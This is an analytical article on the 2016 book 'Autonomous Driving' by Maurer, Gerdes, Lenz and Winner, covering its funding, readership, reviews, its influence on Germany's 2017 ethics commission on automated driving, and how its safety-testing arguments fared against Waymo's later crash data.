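# Reception and influence of "Autonomous Driving: Technical, Legal and Social Aspects" (Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and Winner, 2016)

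## What is the book, how widely was it read, and what did reviewers say?

*Autonomous Driving: Technical, Legal and Social Aspects* (2016) is a collection of 32 chapters about cars that drive without human supervision. Four professors edited it: Markus Maurer, who works on vehicle electronics at the Technical University of Braunschweig; J. Christian Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford; Barbara Lenz, a transport geographer at the German Aerospace Center and Humboldt University in Berlin; and Hermann Winner, an automotive engineer at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It is the English version of *Autonomes Fahren*, which Springer published in 2015, and both editions are free to read online. The editors wanted engineers, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists to write about the same technology. At the time, every prototype on public roads still had a safety driver.

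### The Villa Ladenburg project

The book grew out of the research project "Autonomous Driving – Villa Ladenburg", which ran from October 2012 to September 2014. The Daimler and Benz Foundation (Daimler und Benz Stiftung), based in Ladenburg, funded the project. The foundation put its contribution at 1.5 million euros in *Gesellschaft, Mobilität und Zukunft* (2015), its press release launching the German edition.

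The four editors formed the core team, and three younger researchers (Eva Fraedrich, Walther Wachenfeld and Thomas Winkle) supported them. In the first year the team collected more than 200 questions about autonomous driving and turned them into specification sheets, which set out what each author should answer. About twenty more specialists joined. At a workshop in Stuttgart in November 2013, the core team explained the project's definitions and the kinds of vehicle it had in mind. Before publication, the authors presented their answers for discussion at two more workshops, in Monterey, California, in February 2014 and in the Bavarian village of Walting a month later. This process differed from that of most edited collections, which gather papers their authors would have written anyway.

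The foundation described the result as objective and, above all, independent of interest groups. The same press release carries a statement from Thomas Weber, who chaired the foundation's council and was then the Daimler AG management board member responsible for group research and for development at Mercedes-Benz Cars. The carmaker, as Daimler-Benz AG, had also set up the foundation in 1986, according to Daimler und Benz Stiftung's 2018 annual report, *Jahresbericht 2018*. In that report, the foundation says its purpose is to research how people, environment and technology affect one another. It describes its work as free of political affiliation, which is a narrower claim than freedom from commercial ties.

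Before becoming professors, two of the editors had developed driver-assistance systems in industry, Maurer at Audi and Winner at Bosch. After the book, from May 2016, the foundation funded a project led by Maurer on how automated vehicles should weigh values when they choose a manoeuvre. His partners were Gerdes's group at Stanford, which had support from Daimler AG, and the philosopher Patrick Lin, who had written a chapter on ethics for the book. In the introduction, Maurer thanks Daimler employees for their discussions and for understanding that the researchers were guided by scientific questions and not by commercial interests. None of this shows that Daimler shaped any of the chapters. But the company had a great deal to gain from the technology, it had set up the foundation that paid for the work, and one of its directors chaired the foundation's council. "Independent" here means that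 the authors controlled what they wrote, not that their funder was disinterested.

### Two editions, six parts

The foundation presented the German edition to the press on 5 May 2015. In *Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2015*, the annual report of Maurer's research group, Maurer and Reschka (2015) highlighted the book from among more than twenty publications that year, partly because of its size. The English edition, at 706 pages, came out as an e-book on 21 May 2016 and as a hardcover ten days later. Springer added a paperback in May 2018.

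Both editions open with an introduction and a chapter on use cases. Thirty chapters follow in six parts:

- "Human and Machine" (five chapters) takes in the cultural history of the driverless car, ethics, and how people and automated vehicles will read one another's behaviour.
- "Mobility" (seven chapters) is about politics, new forms of car sharing, land use in cities and the design of the vehicle.
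- "Traffic" (five chapters) deals with road capacity, accident research and freight.
- "Safety" (five chapters) is the most technical part, with chapters on machine perception, on how to approve a vehicle for release, and on data.
- The part on law and liability (four chapters) compares Germany with the United States.
- "Acceptance" (four chapters) asks what individuals, society and customers will put up with.

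Both editions are open access, so anyone can read them for free, and their Creative Commons licences let others copy and share them on stated conditions. Which licence applies is not entirely clear. The notice on Lin's chapter in the German edition, *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), allows only noncommercial use, but the online library Austria-Forum lists its copy of the book under CC BY 4.0, which also permits commercial reuse.

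The foundation also produced a separate book for general readers under the same German title, *Autonomes Fahren*, so a reference that gives only that title could be to either book.

### What the authors meant by autonomous driving

Public debate in 2012 had no agreed vocabulary, and the core team chose its definitions at the outset, in a way Maurer described as highly subjective. The main one came from a working group at the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), which had graded driving systems by how much they leave to the human. The top grade was full automation, in which a vehicle drives without human supervision and, if its performance degrades, must bring itself to the condition of least risk without help.

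That condition is the safe state, and much of the book's engineering depends on it. In a car with driver assistance, the human is the safety system: someone who knows the system's limits, notices faults and takes over. Without that person, the vehicle needs to monitor itself, detect that a sensor or computer is failing, and begin the transition to a safe state before the failure matters. The safe state depends on where the vehicle is. Stopping works in a car park, but Maurer asks what a safe state could be at 65 miles per hour on a motorway. By this standard, nobody had yet built an autonomous car. Maurer cites a researcher named Ohl, who pointed out that every prototype shown on public roads had a safety driver on board and was therefore only partially automated in BASt's terms. On some trips the driver never had to step in, but Maurer does not accept these as evidence that the vehicles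 could manage without one.

Maurer added a second, more philosophical definition, derived from Kant, of autonomy as "self-determination within a superordinate (moral) law". A vehicle's programmers set the law, and the vehicle decides from moment to moment within it. Maurer illustrates the idea with the horse-drawn carriage. A trained horse kept to the road, avoided obstacles and could bring home a driver who was no longer fit to hold the reins. At worst it stopped to graze on the verge, which was a safe state of a kind. Motor cars replaced the horse but lacked these abilities, which autonomous cars are supposed to restore. Experts from other disciplines were divided over the Kantian definition, and some rejected it outright. Maurer found it useful for making engineering students see that writing driving software means putting moral rules into code. The obvious example is a dilemma situation,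 in which a crash is unavoidable and the vehicle's behaviour affects who is harmed.

To keep 32 chapters on the same subject, the team also fixed four use cases, meaning four kinds of automated driving for all authors to analyse:

- The motorway pilot drives by itself on motorways only. The person at the wheel is free to do other things until the exit comes up, and then drives on.
- With valet parking, people get out at their destination and the empty car finds its own parking space. It returns when they call it.
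- Full automation with an available driver extends the motorway pilot to most of the road network. A human drives only on those stretches where the vehicle may not or cannot drive itself.
- The vehicle on demand drives everywhere, with passengers, with goods or with nobody inside, and never needs a driver. It is the closest of the four to what companies now run as robotaxis.

The "available driver" in this scheme widens the range of places the car can go. The driver is not there to handle faults, because a fully automated vehicle has to reach a safe state without help.

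### Readership

No one has a reliable count of the book's readers, largely because it is open access. Springer's site, open-access libraries and e-book catalogues all host copies, and each tracks only its own traffic, if it tracks any. The licence also allows anyone to share the file.

The available measures also record different acts. An access is a request for a page or file on a publisher's site, so one student who opens six chapters on a laptop and again on a phone can generate a dozen accesses. A download is a saved copy, which may go unread or be shared with a whole seminar. A citation is a listing of the book or one of its chapters in a later work's references. Citations are better evidence of use, though authors also cite works they disagree with or have barely opened, and the count varies by database.

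The most detailed figures for the English edition come from Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research. Its page for *Autonomous Driving* showed 1,024 readers on Mendeley, a program for organising references, in April 2024 and 1,047 in September 2024. A "reader" is a Mendeley user who has saved the title to a personal library, so people were still adding the book eight years after publication, at a rate of four or five a month.

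Most of the book's Mendeley readers seem to have been students. Of the 683 whose status was known, 514, or three in four, were studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree, and only 70 listed themselves as researchers. Engineers and computer scientists made up about 62 percent of those with a known discipline, followed by business with 73 readers and the social sciences with 54. This is a fairly technical audience for a book its editors intended equally for specialists, stakeholders and the public, but Mendeley is an academic tool that few civil servants or ordinary drivers would use.

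Altmetric recorded little attention to the book outside universities. Its September count included 6 news outlets, 5 blogs, 28 users of X, 5 patents, 5 Wikipedia pages and 2 policy sources. The news and policy figures are probably too low for the work as a whole, because Altmetric attached its counts to the English edition's identifier. The open-access library record for Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues' *Autonomous Driving* (2016) confirms that this edition has its own identifier. German newspapers that covered the launch in May 2015 and German officials who cited "Autonomes Fahren" were referring to the German edition, which has a separate record.

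One catalogue of free e-books has recorded 2,660 downloads of the book through its own links, in an undated count. Nearly all were PDFs, and 975 came from the OAPEN Library, an open-access collection. The count covers only a small part of the traffic, because most people who look for the book by title will land on Springer's page and never use the catalogue.

Citations are split in the same way, but more severely. Authors usually cite a chapter rather than the whole book, and with 32 chapters in two editions, a database can hold 64 chapter entries besides the two for the book. Lin's chapter, "Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars", appeared in English in both editions, so it has a 2015 entry and a 2016 entry, and scholars who relied on the same argument may have cited either. Anyone ranking the chapters by influence would have to merge these entries first, and a raw count for one edition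 will understate chapters that circulated early in German-speaking countries.

We can say with some confidence that the book found a lasting place in university teaching and student research. The thousand-odd Mendeley users give a minimum size for that academic audience, but we can't use them to estimate the total number of readers.

### Two reviews

*Autonomous Driving* received few formal reviews. Altmetric had registered a single book reviewer for the English edition by September 2024. Springer's page for the book quotes a favourable review by James Van Speybroeck, published in *Computing Reviews* in August 2016. Van Speybroeck thought the editors had done "a superb job" of finding contributors, said the book covered virtually every personal and professional concern, and strongly recommended it to anyone with an interest in the field. The excerpt was chosen by the publisher and has a cut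 in the middle, so it shows that he liked the book but may omit reservations.

The other review, *Buchbesprechung* (Dickmanns, 2015), is longer and much angrier. Ernst Dickmanns, a German pioneer of cars that steer by camera, published it on the web on 19 July 2015, two months after the German edition came out. Dickmanns went through the volume part by part and judged the safety and law parts to be its successful core, because the safety part set out technical foundations and concrete development steps, and the law part took up uncertainties that politicians and legal scholars had to resolve. Dickmanns also thought that the four use cases gave the book a good structure, which the authors mostly followed, but found the German word for the available driver, *Verfügbarkeitsfahrer*, rather repulsive.

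Dickmanns criticized the parts on mobility, traffic and acceptance as largely speculative. Hardly any practical experience with automated vehicles existed, so authors writing about future cities or customers' trust had almost nothing to observe. Dickmanns took their frequent use of the subjunctive as a sign that they knew this. The acceptance part drew on the second-hand impressions of people who had never ridden in an automated car, and Dickmanns asked whether it would have been better to save the effort and the paper. Dickmanns preferred a Morgan Stanley report of November 2013, which covered nearly the same range more precisely in about 100 pages.

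Dickmanns also complained in his review that the book nowhere separates two technical approaches. Some developers, Google among them, relied on very precise digital maps and satellite positioning. Others, including Dickmanns, wanted vehicles that find their way by sight, as people do, and can therefore cope with places they have never been. He argued that the book's conclusions on mobility, traffic and safety would be quite different for the second approach. This seems a fairer criticism than the one about speculation. A foundation that commissions a book on social consequences before the technology arrives is asking for conjecture, and the authors were open about the uncertainty, but they could have specified which technology they meant.

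The book's account of history angered Dickmanns most. He objected that it leaves out the vehicles that founded the field: the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, and VaMoRs, a five-tonne German van that carried all its cameras and computers and first drove itself in the mid-1980s. It also omits a demonstration in October 1994, when two Mercedes S-Class cars carrying guests drove more than 1,000 kilometres in ordinary traffic on motorways around Paris, changing lanes and overtaking by themselves at up to 130 km/h. Dickmanns wrote that readers instead get magazine fantasies, film tricks and, as the high point of real engineering, a small cart on bicycle wheels that crossed a room full of obstacles in 1979. The cart depended on a separate computer in the laboratory and had to stop to scan its surroundings. Dickmanns thought the omissions were deliberate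 and accused the book of falsifying history for a lay public.

Maurer explains in the introduction that, for lack of space, the book leaves out a narrative history and a survey of the state of the art. He refers readers to a separate survey by Richard Matthaei and colleagues for the technology, and to Fabian Kröger's chapter for the driverless car as a vision and as science fiction. In the English edition he also mentions PROMETHEUS, the European research programme of 1987 to 1994 that ended with the Paris drive, but only its aim of improving traffic flow, not the drive itself. Lack of space is a believable reason for having no history chapter, but a weak one for leaving out a sentence on Paris in a book of some 700 pages. Dickmanns had a personal stake, since the missing vehicles included his own. In the review he protests that the name of the German pioneer of the field is almost entirely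 suppressed, appearing once in a footnote and once in a faulty citation.

Dickmanns also alleges plagiarism in the review, saying that the comparison with the horse-drawn carriage, on the second page of the German edition, comes from a talk that Maurer's doctoral supervisor gave at an international conference in 1986 and that has been available in writing ever since. The supervisor, whom the review does not name, is almost certainly Dickmanns, since Maurer took a doctorate at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, where Dickmanns was a professor. In the English edition, Maurer attributes the play on the word "automobile" to pioneers of the field, who had enjoyed it for decades, and gives a numbered reference both there and at the sentence on the autonomy that was lost with the horses. Whether this answers the complaint depends on whose work the reference cites and whether the German text that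 Dickmanns read also had it. The charge remains an allegation by a reviewer with a personal grievance. Dickmanns still recommended the book for its good chapters, "despite these serious shortcomings".

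## Did the book influence policy?

German officials were already discussing automated driving while the book was being written, and in 2016 the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an ethics commission on the subject. The commission's report cited three chapters of the German edition, and two of the book's contributors, Maurer and Armin Grunwald, took part in the commission's work. The book therefore reached people who made policy, but it is much harder to show that it changed their decisions.

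A citation shows that someone who helped draft a document knew the work and thought it relevant. A contributor to the book who sits on a committee can bring its ideas there, but also brings knowledge from elsewhere. Resemblance between a policy and the book doesn't show a link, because German specialists in automated driving were a small group in those years and worked from the same official definitions and court judgments.

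### The transport ministry's round table

Maurer himself makes the earliest claim of influence, in the book's introduction. He writes that members of the Villa Ladenburg project had taken part in a round table on automated driving at the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI) since December 2013, and that the project's findings "flowed, and continue to flow" into the round table's reports.

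According to *Zukunft des autonomen Automobils*, a written answer from the federal government to members of parliament, the ministry set up the round table in November 2013 to agree on a national position, especially for international talks. TU Braunschweig's publication list, *Weitere Veröffentlichungen*, includes a 2015 report on research needs by the round table's research group. Five of the report's 29 authors also worked on the book: Maurer, Lenz, Fraedrich, the engineer Andreas Reschka, and the report's first-listed author, Tom Gasser of BASt, the highway research institute. Maurer's group at TU Braunschweig wrote in its annual report that it was pleased the round table and the research group valued its expertise.

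The evidence supports Maurer's account of who attended, and people who had just spent two years on the project presumably used what they had learned. But we can't tell from the authors' names alone which findings, if any, went into the round table's reports, and there is reason to expect fewer than Maurer implies. The book was entirely about full automation, while the government said in the same written answer that driverless vehicles and full automation were not then under consideration, and it took the questions to be about partial and high automation only. Maurer did expect some findings to be useful for highly automated cars and driver assistance as well, so those may have gone into the reports.

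Some of these people continued advising for years. Gasser and Maurer both co-wrote the 2024 *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (Gasser, Frey and colleagues), which is about driving vehicles by remote control. Their involvement reflects their standing in the field, which they had before the book.

### Three citations in the ethics commission's report

The ethics commission first met on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, car industry executives and the heads of Germany's largest motoring club and its consumer federation. They held five plenary meetings, divided the subject among five working groups and took test drives in experimental vehicles. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to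 acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from the German academy of engineering. The ministry's English version, BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), has 20 ethical rules, a longer discussion of the reasoning and open questions, and a 29-item bibliography.

Three of those 29 items are chapters from the German edition, by Patrick Lin, Armin Grunwald and Ingo Wolf. A fourth is a 2014 article in a transport journal by Fraedrich and Lenz, who both worked on the project. Three chapters is a respectable share, though the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Alexander Hevelke also have three entries between them. However, the commission gave no references for the rules themselves. It cited the three chapters only in footnotes to the discussion, each time for a fairly small point.

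The commission cites Lin's chapter in footnote 2, while discussing a highly automated car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or carry on towards the children. In the automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would have to make that choice. The footnote supports the commission's inference that, in the extreme case, programmers or machines could make the "correct" ethical decision about a person's death. The English note begins "Cf also", but the German original has "So auch", which means roughly that Lin takes the same view. (The German text is an annex to Bundesregierung (2017), the federal government's response to the commission.) The drafters therefore counted Lin as agreeing with them, though only on this inference. They then object, without citing him, that even a correct decision would be somebody else's, made in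 general terms by a person who can't see the situation, and that the state might end up prescribing the right ethical choice for everyone.

In footnote 16, the commission cites Wolf's chapter on how people and autonomous agents interact. The footnote supports the commission's point that people who hand a task to machines lose skills that need constant practice, both in driving and in medical operations. The commission could have made this point without the book, because the same footnote cites an older source, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation".

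Footnote 17 refers to Grunwald's chapter on the societal risks of autonomous driving. The commission warns that digital control of road traffic would expose another essential part of the infrastructure to breakdowns and hacking. It accepts this if the risks are low, and wants manufacturers and the state to do more for cyber security. The footnote seems to have dropped out of the German text that parliament printed, where the numbers jump from 16 to 18, but the chapter is still in the bibliography. Grunwald was a member of the commission, so his colleagues could have learned his views from him directly rather than from the book.

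The commission's footnote 8 lists five works on whether a car may sacrifice some lives to save others, the question for which the commission became best known. None of them comes from the book, although Lin and Gerdes had both written about dilemma situations in it. The commission cited Grunwald's chapter, from the part on acceptance that Dickmanns had criticized, but nothing from the parts on safety and law that he had praised.

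### The book's contributors at the commission

Maurer was one of nine outside experts who gave short talks and took questions at a commission hearing in January 2017. He spoke about the technological and societal aspects of autonomous driving, a topic close to the book's subtitle. Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemma situations, and Joachim Damasky of the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) about how drivers and machines interact. The commission recorded the topic of Maurer's talk but not its content, so we can't compare what he said with what the commission wrote.

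Grunwald had far more opportunity to shape the result, as a full member who chaired the working group on the conditions of interaction between humans and machines. But there were good reasons apart from the book to appoint Grunwald, who ran the institute for technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the office that advises the German parliament on the consequences of new technology.

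Renata Jungo Brüngger, the member of Daimler's board of management responsible for integrity and legal affairs, also had a seat on the commission. Daimler's foundation had paid for the book, but the simpler explanation for her appointment is that the minister wanted carmakers represented, since Volkswagen's head of research and development, Ulrich Eichhorn, was also a member.

### Rules that resemble the book

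Several of the commission's 20 rules deal with the book's main themes, but those themes were widely shared by 2017. In the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, a collection of expert reactions for journalists, one expert commented that other groups had already described many of the rules as rather abstract goals.

The closest match is rule 19, which requires the vehicle to enter a "safe condition" without human assistance in an emergency. This amounts to the book's safe state. But the book took that idea from the BASt project group that produced Gasser, Arzt and colleagues' *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*. Gasser led the group, and Maurer was a member. The commission could have picked up the idea from the book, BASt, Maurer in person or any engineer in the industry, and two of those sources involve the same few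 people. The commission also called for a common definition of the safe condition, so Maurer's question about what a car should do at motorway speed was still open. The commission used a VDA chart for its levels of automation.

For accidents that the vehicle can't avoid, Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. People who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule resembles Lin's chapter, in which he asks whether a car should hit a young girl or an elderly woman, but the commission cited as its authority a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act. That Act would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court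 held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would reduce them to instruments.

The commission then had to work out how far this judgment applies to software. When programmers write the code, nobody knows who will be in the accident. If the code lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It still refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several others. The case is harder when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. Choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to the commission, but its members didn't fully agree and asked for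 more research. They based this argument on constitutional law and cited no chapter of the book for it.

The commission's rule 8 states that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the specific situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Maurer had used Kant to describe the vehicle's autonomy, whereas the commission used him to defend the autonomy of the people in and around the car. It argued that those people no longer govern themselves if a programmer settles a question of life and death beforehand. Maurer and the commission both saw that software for dilemma situations contains moral decisions, but the commission took this as a reason for restraint. Kant is such a common reference in German legal thought that his appearance in both texts is weak evidence that the commission borrowed from the book.

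Rule 8 also suggests a public agency to collect lessons from accidents involving automated vehicles. An expert quoted by Science Media Center pointed out that the ministry's scientific advisory board made the same suggestion.

Rule 2 allows the authorities to license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition the commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 5 requires engineers to design vehicles so that critical situations, including dilemmas, don't arise. They can do this by limiting where a vehicle operates, improving its sensors and brakes, and making it drive defensively. The commission admitted that rule 2 leaves open how much safer than people automated systems must be before society accepts them, and which methods could reliably show that they are. The book has a chapter on approving vehicles for release that addresses the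 question of methods, but the commission didn't cite it. This omission is the best evidence that the drafters consulted the book for its ethics and social science, not its engineering.

Under rule 10, responsibility moves from the motorist to the manufacturers and system operators, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. The book's law chapters also cover liability, but the commission could start from existing German law, which already held manufacturers liable for defective products. The commission compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag goes off wrongly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. Several members of the commission were law professors or former judges and prosecutors, who needed little introduction to the subject.

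### What the government took up

The German federal government sent its action plan to parliament in August 2017, two months after the commission reported. It welcomed the results and promised seven sets of measures. The most ambitious was a legal framework for programming driving computers, which would make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding. The government restated three of them: vehicles must avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property, and nobody may rank people by personal characteristics.

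The government also promised to continue the debate on dilemma situations and to prepare for a public institution to accompany it. Drivers would in principle decide who receives the data from their cars, and nobody would have to use an automated system. A neutral body, which the government had yet to choose, would receive a catalogue of traffic scenarios and develop general standards from it. Other measures dealt with public information, international standards and road traffic law, which parliament had already amended to allow high and full automation.

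Two ideas that matter a great deal in the book, the positive balance of risks and the safe state, appear in the government's summary of the commission's findings but not in the plan's list of measures. The ban on offsetting victims is also only in the summary, although the promised framework would presumably have covered it. Parliament gave some of the commission's principles legal force in a 2021 Act.

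The government cited no academic work in the plan. If the book influenced the plan, it must have done so through the commission, whose documented links to the book are three footnotes, one member and one short talk.

### Outside Germany

In 2016 Gerdes became the first chief innovation officer of the US Department of Transportation. That September, in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, the department asked developers to consider ethics, including conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. Gerdes had written on ethics for the book and was well placed to contribute to that part of the policy, but his post alone is not evidence that he wrote it or that the book was its source.

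The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of automated vehicles, which reported in 2020, and the Law Commissions in Britain later worked on many of the same questions about risk, responsibility and law. Anyone regulating driverless cars can be expected to address these questions, so the overlap alone is not evidence that these bodies used the book. Altmetric lists two policy sources for the English edition, but this is only weak evidence that official citations are rare, since the ethics commission cited the German edition.

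## Which of its claims about safety and deployment held up?

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner wrote the chapter on vehicle release, which the ethics commission didn't cite. Their main conclusion was that road tests can't prove, before a car goes into service, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That conclusion has held up. Other chapters' forecasts about accident numbers and which vehicles would arrive first have a more mixed record.

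### Billions of test kilometres

Carmakers test a new model with trained drivers and assume that any licensed driver can handle situations the tests missed. Mercedes covered 36 million test kilometres before releasing one generation of its E-Class. That assumption fails for a car with no driver, and Wachenfeld and Winner knew of no valid way to test whether a machine has the general competence of a licensed driver. The accident record was the only remaining basis for comparison. In 2012 the German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one every 210 million kilometres.

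If fatal crashes happen independently, at an average of one every d kilometres, the number in a test of s kilometres follows a Poisson distribution with mean s/d, and the probability of having none is e^(−s/d). To be 95 percent confident that a vehicle is no worse than human drivers, a tester needs a distance that a worse vehicle would have less than a 5 percent chance of driving without a fatal crash. Setting e^(−s/d) = 0.05 gives s = d × ln 20, or about 3d. The vehicle would have to drive about 630 million kilometres without a fatal crash on German roads as a whole, and nearly 2 billion on motorways, where Wachenfeld and Winner put d at 662 million kilometres.

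A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would pass even this test only one time in twenty, and it would need to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance. A longer test can allow for some fatal crashes. Over a distance of roughly 10d, with up to five fatal crashes allowed, a vehicle about twice as safe as human drivers has an even chance of passing. The chapter's headline figures come from this calculation. They are 2.1 billion kilometres on German roads in general and 6.62 billion on motorways, which is more than 180 times the distance driven in the E-Class programme. Safer roads require longer tests, and any change to the system could mean driving the whole distance again.

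Wachenfeld and Winner called this the "approval-trap". They presented it as a theoretical exercise with freely chosen assumptions, and they didn't insist that automated cars must be safer than human drivers, since society accepts extra risk from motorcycles in return for other benefits. But the result doesn't depend on German figures. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did a similar calculation with US death rates and found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a fatality.

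The blog Driverless Future objects that fatal crashes are only one measure of safety, and that crashes and injuries are much easier to count because they happen more often. This is correct and turned out to matter a great deal, but it doesn't refute the argument about deaths, because a car could have fewer minor collisions than human drivers and still have more of the rare fatal ones.

### How developers got round the problem

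Wachenfeld and Winner suggested three ways out of the trap: introduce automation step by step, reduce the number of test cases, and move some testing to simulators and closed tracks. Developers have since done all three.

PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, developed a way to test automated motorway driving using scenarios. Winner's university in Darmstadt was a partner. Engineers define a type of event, such as another car cutting in, and set ranges for its variables, such as the gap and the two cars' speeds. They then run many combinations in simulation and repeat a selection with real cars. This lets them test the few difficult seconds without driving millions of uneventful kilometres. The method works only if the scenarios include the situations that matter and the simulation behaves like the real world, and Wachenfeld and Winner had warned about both conditions.

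Developers also began to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can combine simulation, track tests, road tests and an audit of how the company works, so it doesn't have to rely on a single piece of evidence. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether the combined evidence is sufficient.

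Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows how far developers departed from the statistical test. It had been carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that drivers would normally report to the police in its first million driverless miles. It supported this record with collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes. Those million miles (1.6 million kilometres) are less than a thousandth of the 2.1 billion kilometres in the book. California licensed driverless services without requiring anything close to 2.1 billion kilometres.

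Wachenfeld and Winner thought it unlikely that autonomous vehicles would arrive without intermediate steps. Waymo skipped the stage at which a car shares the driving with its owner, though it expanded gradually from one area to the next. They were right that, statistically, the best place to start is wherever human drivers make the most mistakes, because an autonomous vehicle has a shorter distance between mistakes to beat there. City streets fit that description far better than motorways, and robotaxis started in cities.

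### What Waymo's crash record can prove

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, including those that others caused, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

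The table below gives the reductions Waymo reports for this distance. The other columns follow from these by arithmetic, and the last applies the 3d rule to each kind of crash.

| Kind of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Crash-free distance needed (3d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | about 1,026 | about 185 | 1.3 million km |
| Any airbag deployment | 82% | about 435 | about 78 | 3 million km |
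| Serious injury or worse | 95% | about 58 | about 3 | 23 million km |

Waymo passed these distances long ago. It has had crashes, so the crash-free test doesn't apply, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 58 and 3. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025) warned that strong results from small samples can collapse when more data come in. Waymo's result has held up so far, with the reduction in serious crashes at 92 percent in an earlier Waymo update and 94 percent after 220 million miles, as Quartz (2026) reported, before it reached 95 percent.

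The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers a shorter distance, 56.7 million miles. Researchers at Waymo divided crashes into 11 types and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The overall improvement therefore extends to people outside the car.

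The evidence from Waymo has limits. Waymo's own staff did much of the analysis, although the underlying crash reports go to the government. The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo is better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The benchmarks are for surface streets and leave out motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance, so the results can't be applied to the map-free vehicles that Dickmanns wanted the book to treat separately. The total also combines several software versions and more than one type of car, which would count as separate tests under Wachenfeld and Winner's strict standard.

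The data are not yet enough to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault has to count the crash. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, assuming the same US fatality rate; with two, it rises to nearly 580 million. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the same collisions cause both, but doesn't prove it.

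Wachenfeld and Winner were right that nobody could obtain the statistical evidence of safety before release. They feared this would prevent release, but the regulator accepted other evidence and let Waymo run a commercial service on public streets. Waymo then obtained most of the statistical evidence from that service.

### Forecasts of fewer accidents

The book's most precise predictions are in Winkle's chapter, *Safety Benefits of Automated Vehicles* (2016). It predicts that, with increasing automation, accidents could fall by 10 percent by 2020, 19 percent by 2030, 23 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 71 percent by 2060, and that cars would cause almost none by 2070.

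The numbers come from Daimler's accident researchers, as Winkle states. They started from the 198,175 accidents with injuries that cars mainly caused in Germany in 2010, and combined accident data with experts' guesses about when automated cars would go on sale and how quickly people would buy them. They left out technical failures and accidents caused by other road users. Winkle called the result an initial rough estimate and wrote that such forecasts had only limited validity.

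Winkle also explained why such estimates tend to be too high. Researchers often count every accident that a system could influence, which he calls its area of action. The accidents it would prevent, its area of efficiency, are usually far fewer. In one study of a system that warns drivers about crossing traffic, the share of accidents avoided ranged from 9.9 to 73.3 percent, depending on how quickly drivers reacted and how hard they braked. With a range this wide for a single warning system, a percentage for 2060 can't be much more than an illustration.

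Only the forecast for 2020 can be checked so far, and the accident statistics don't support it. Germany had about 288,000 crashes with injuries in 2010 and about 300,000 in 2019. The number fell to about 264,000 in 2020, but the pandemic had reduced traffic. These figures don't strictly refute the forecast, because traffic grew over the decade and automatic braking may have prevented many crashes. But nobody could buy a fully automated car in Germany in 2020, so any benefit came from driver assistance.

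Road deaths are no better a test of the book's safety claims. Winkle gives 3,475 deaths for Germany in 2015, and Oxford Law Blogs (2022) puts the later toll at about 2,600 a year. Deaths fell by about a quarter with hardly any automated cars on the road. Winkle had cautioned that the many overlapping safety measures make it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

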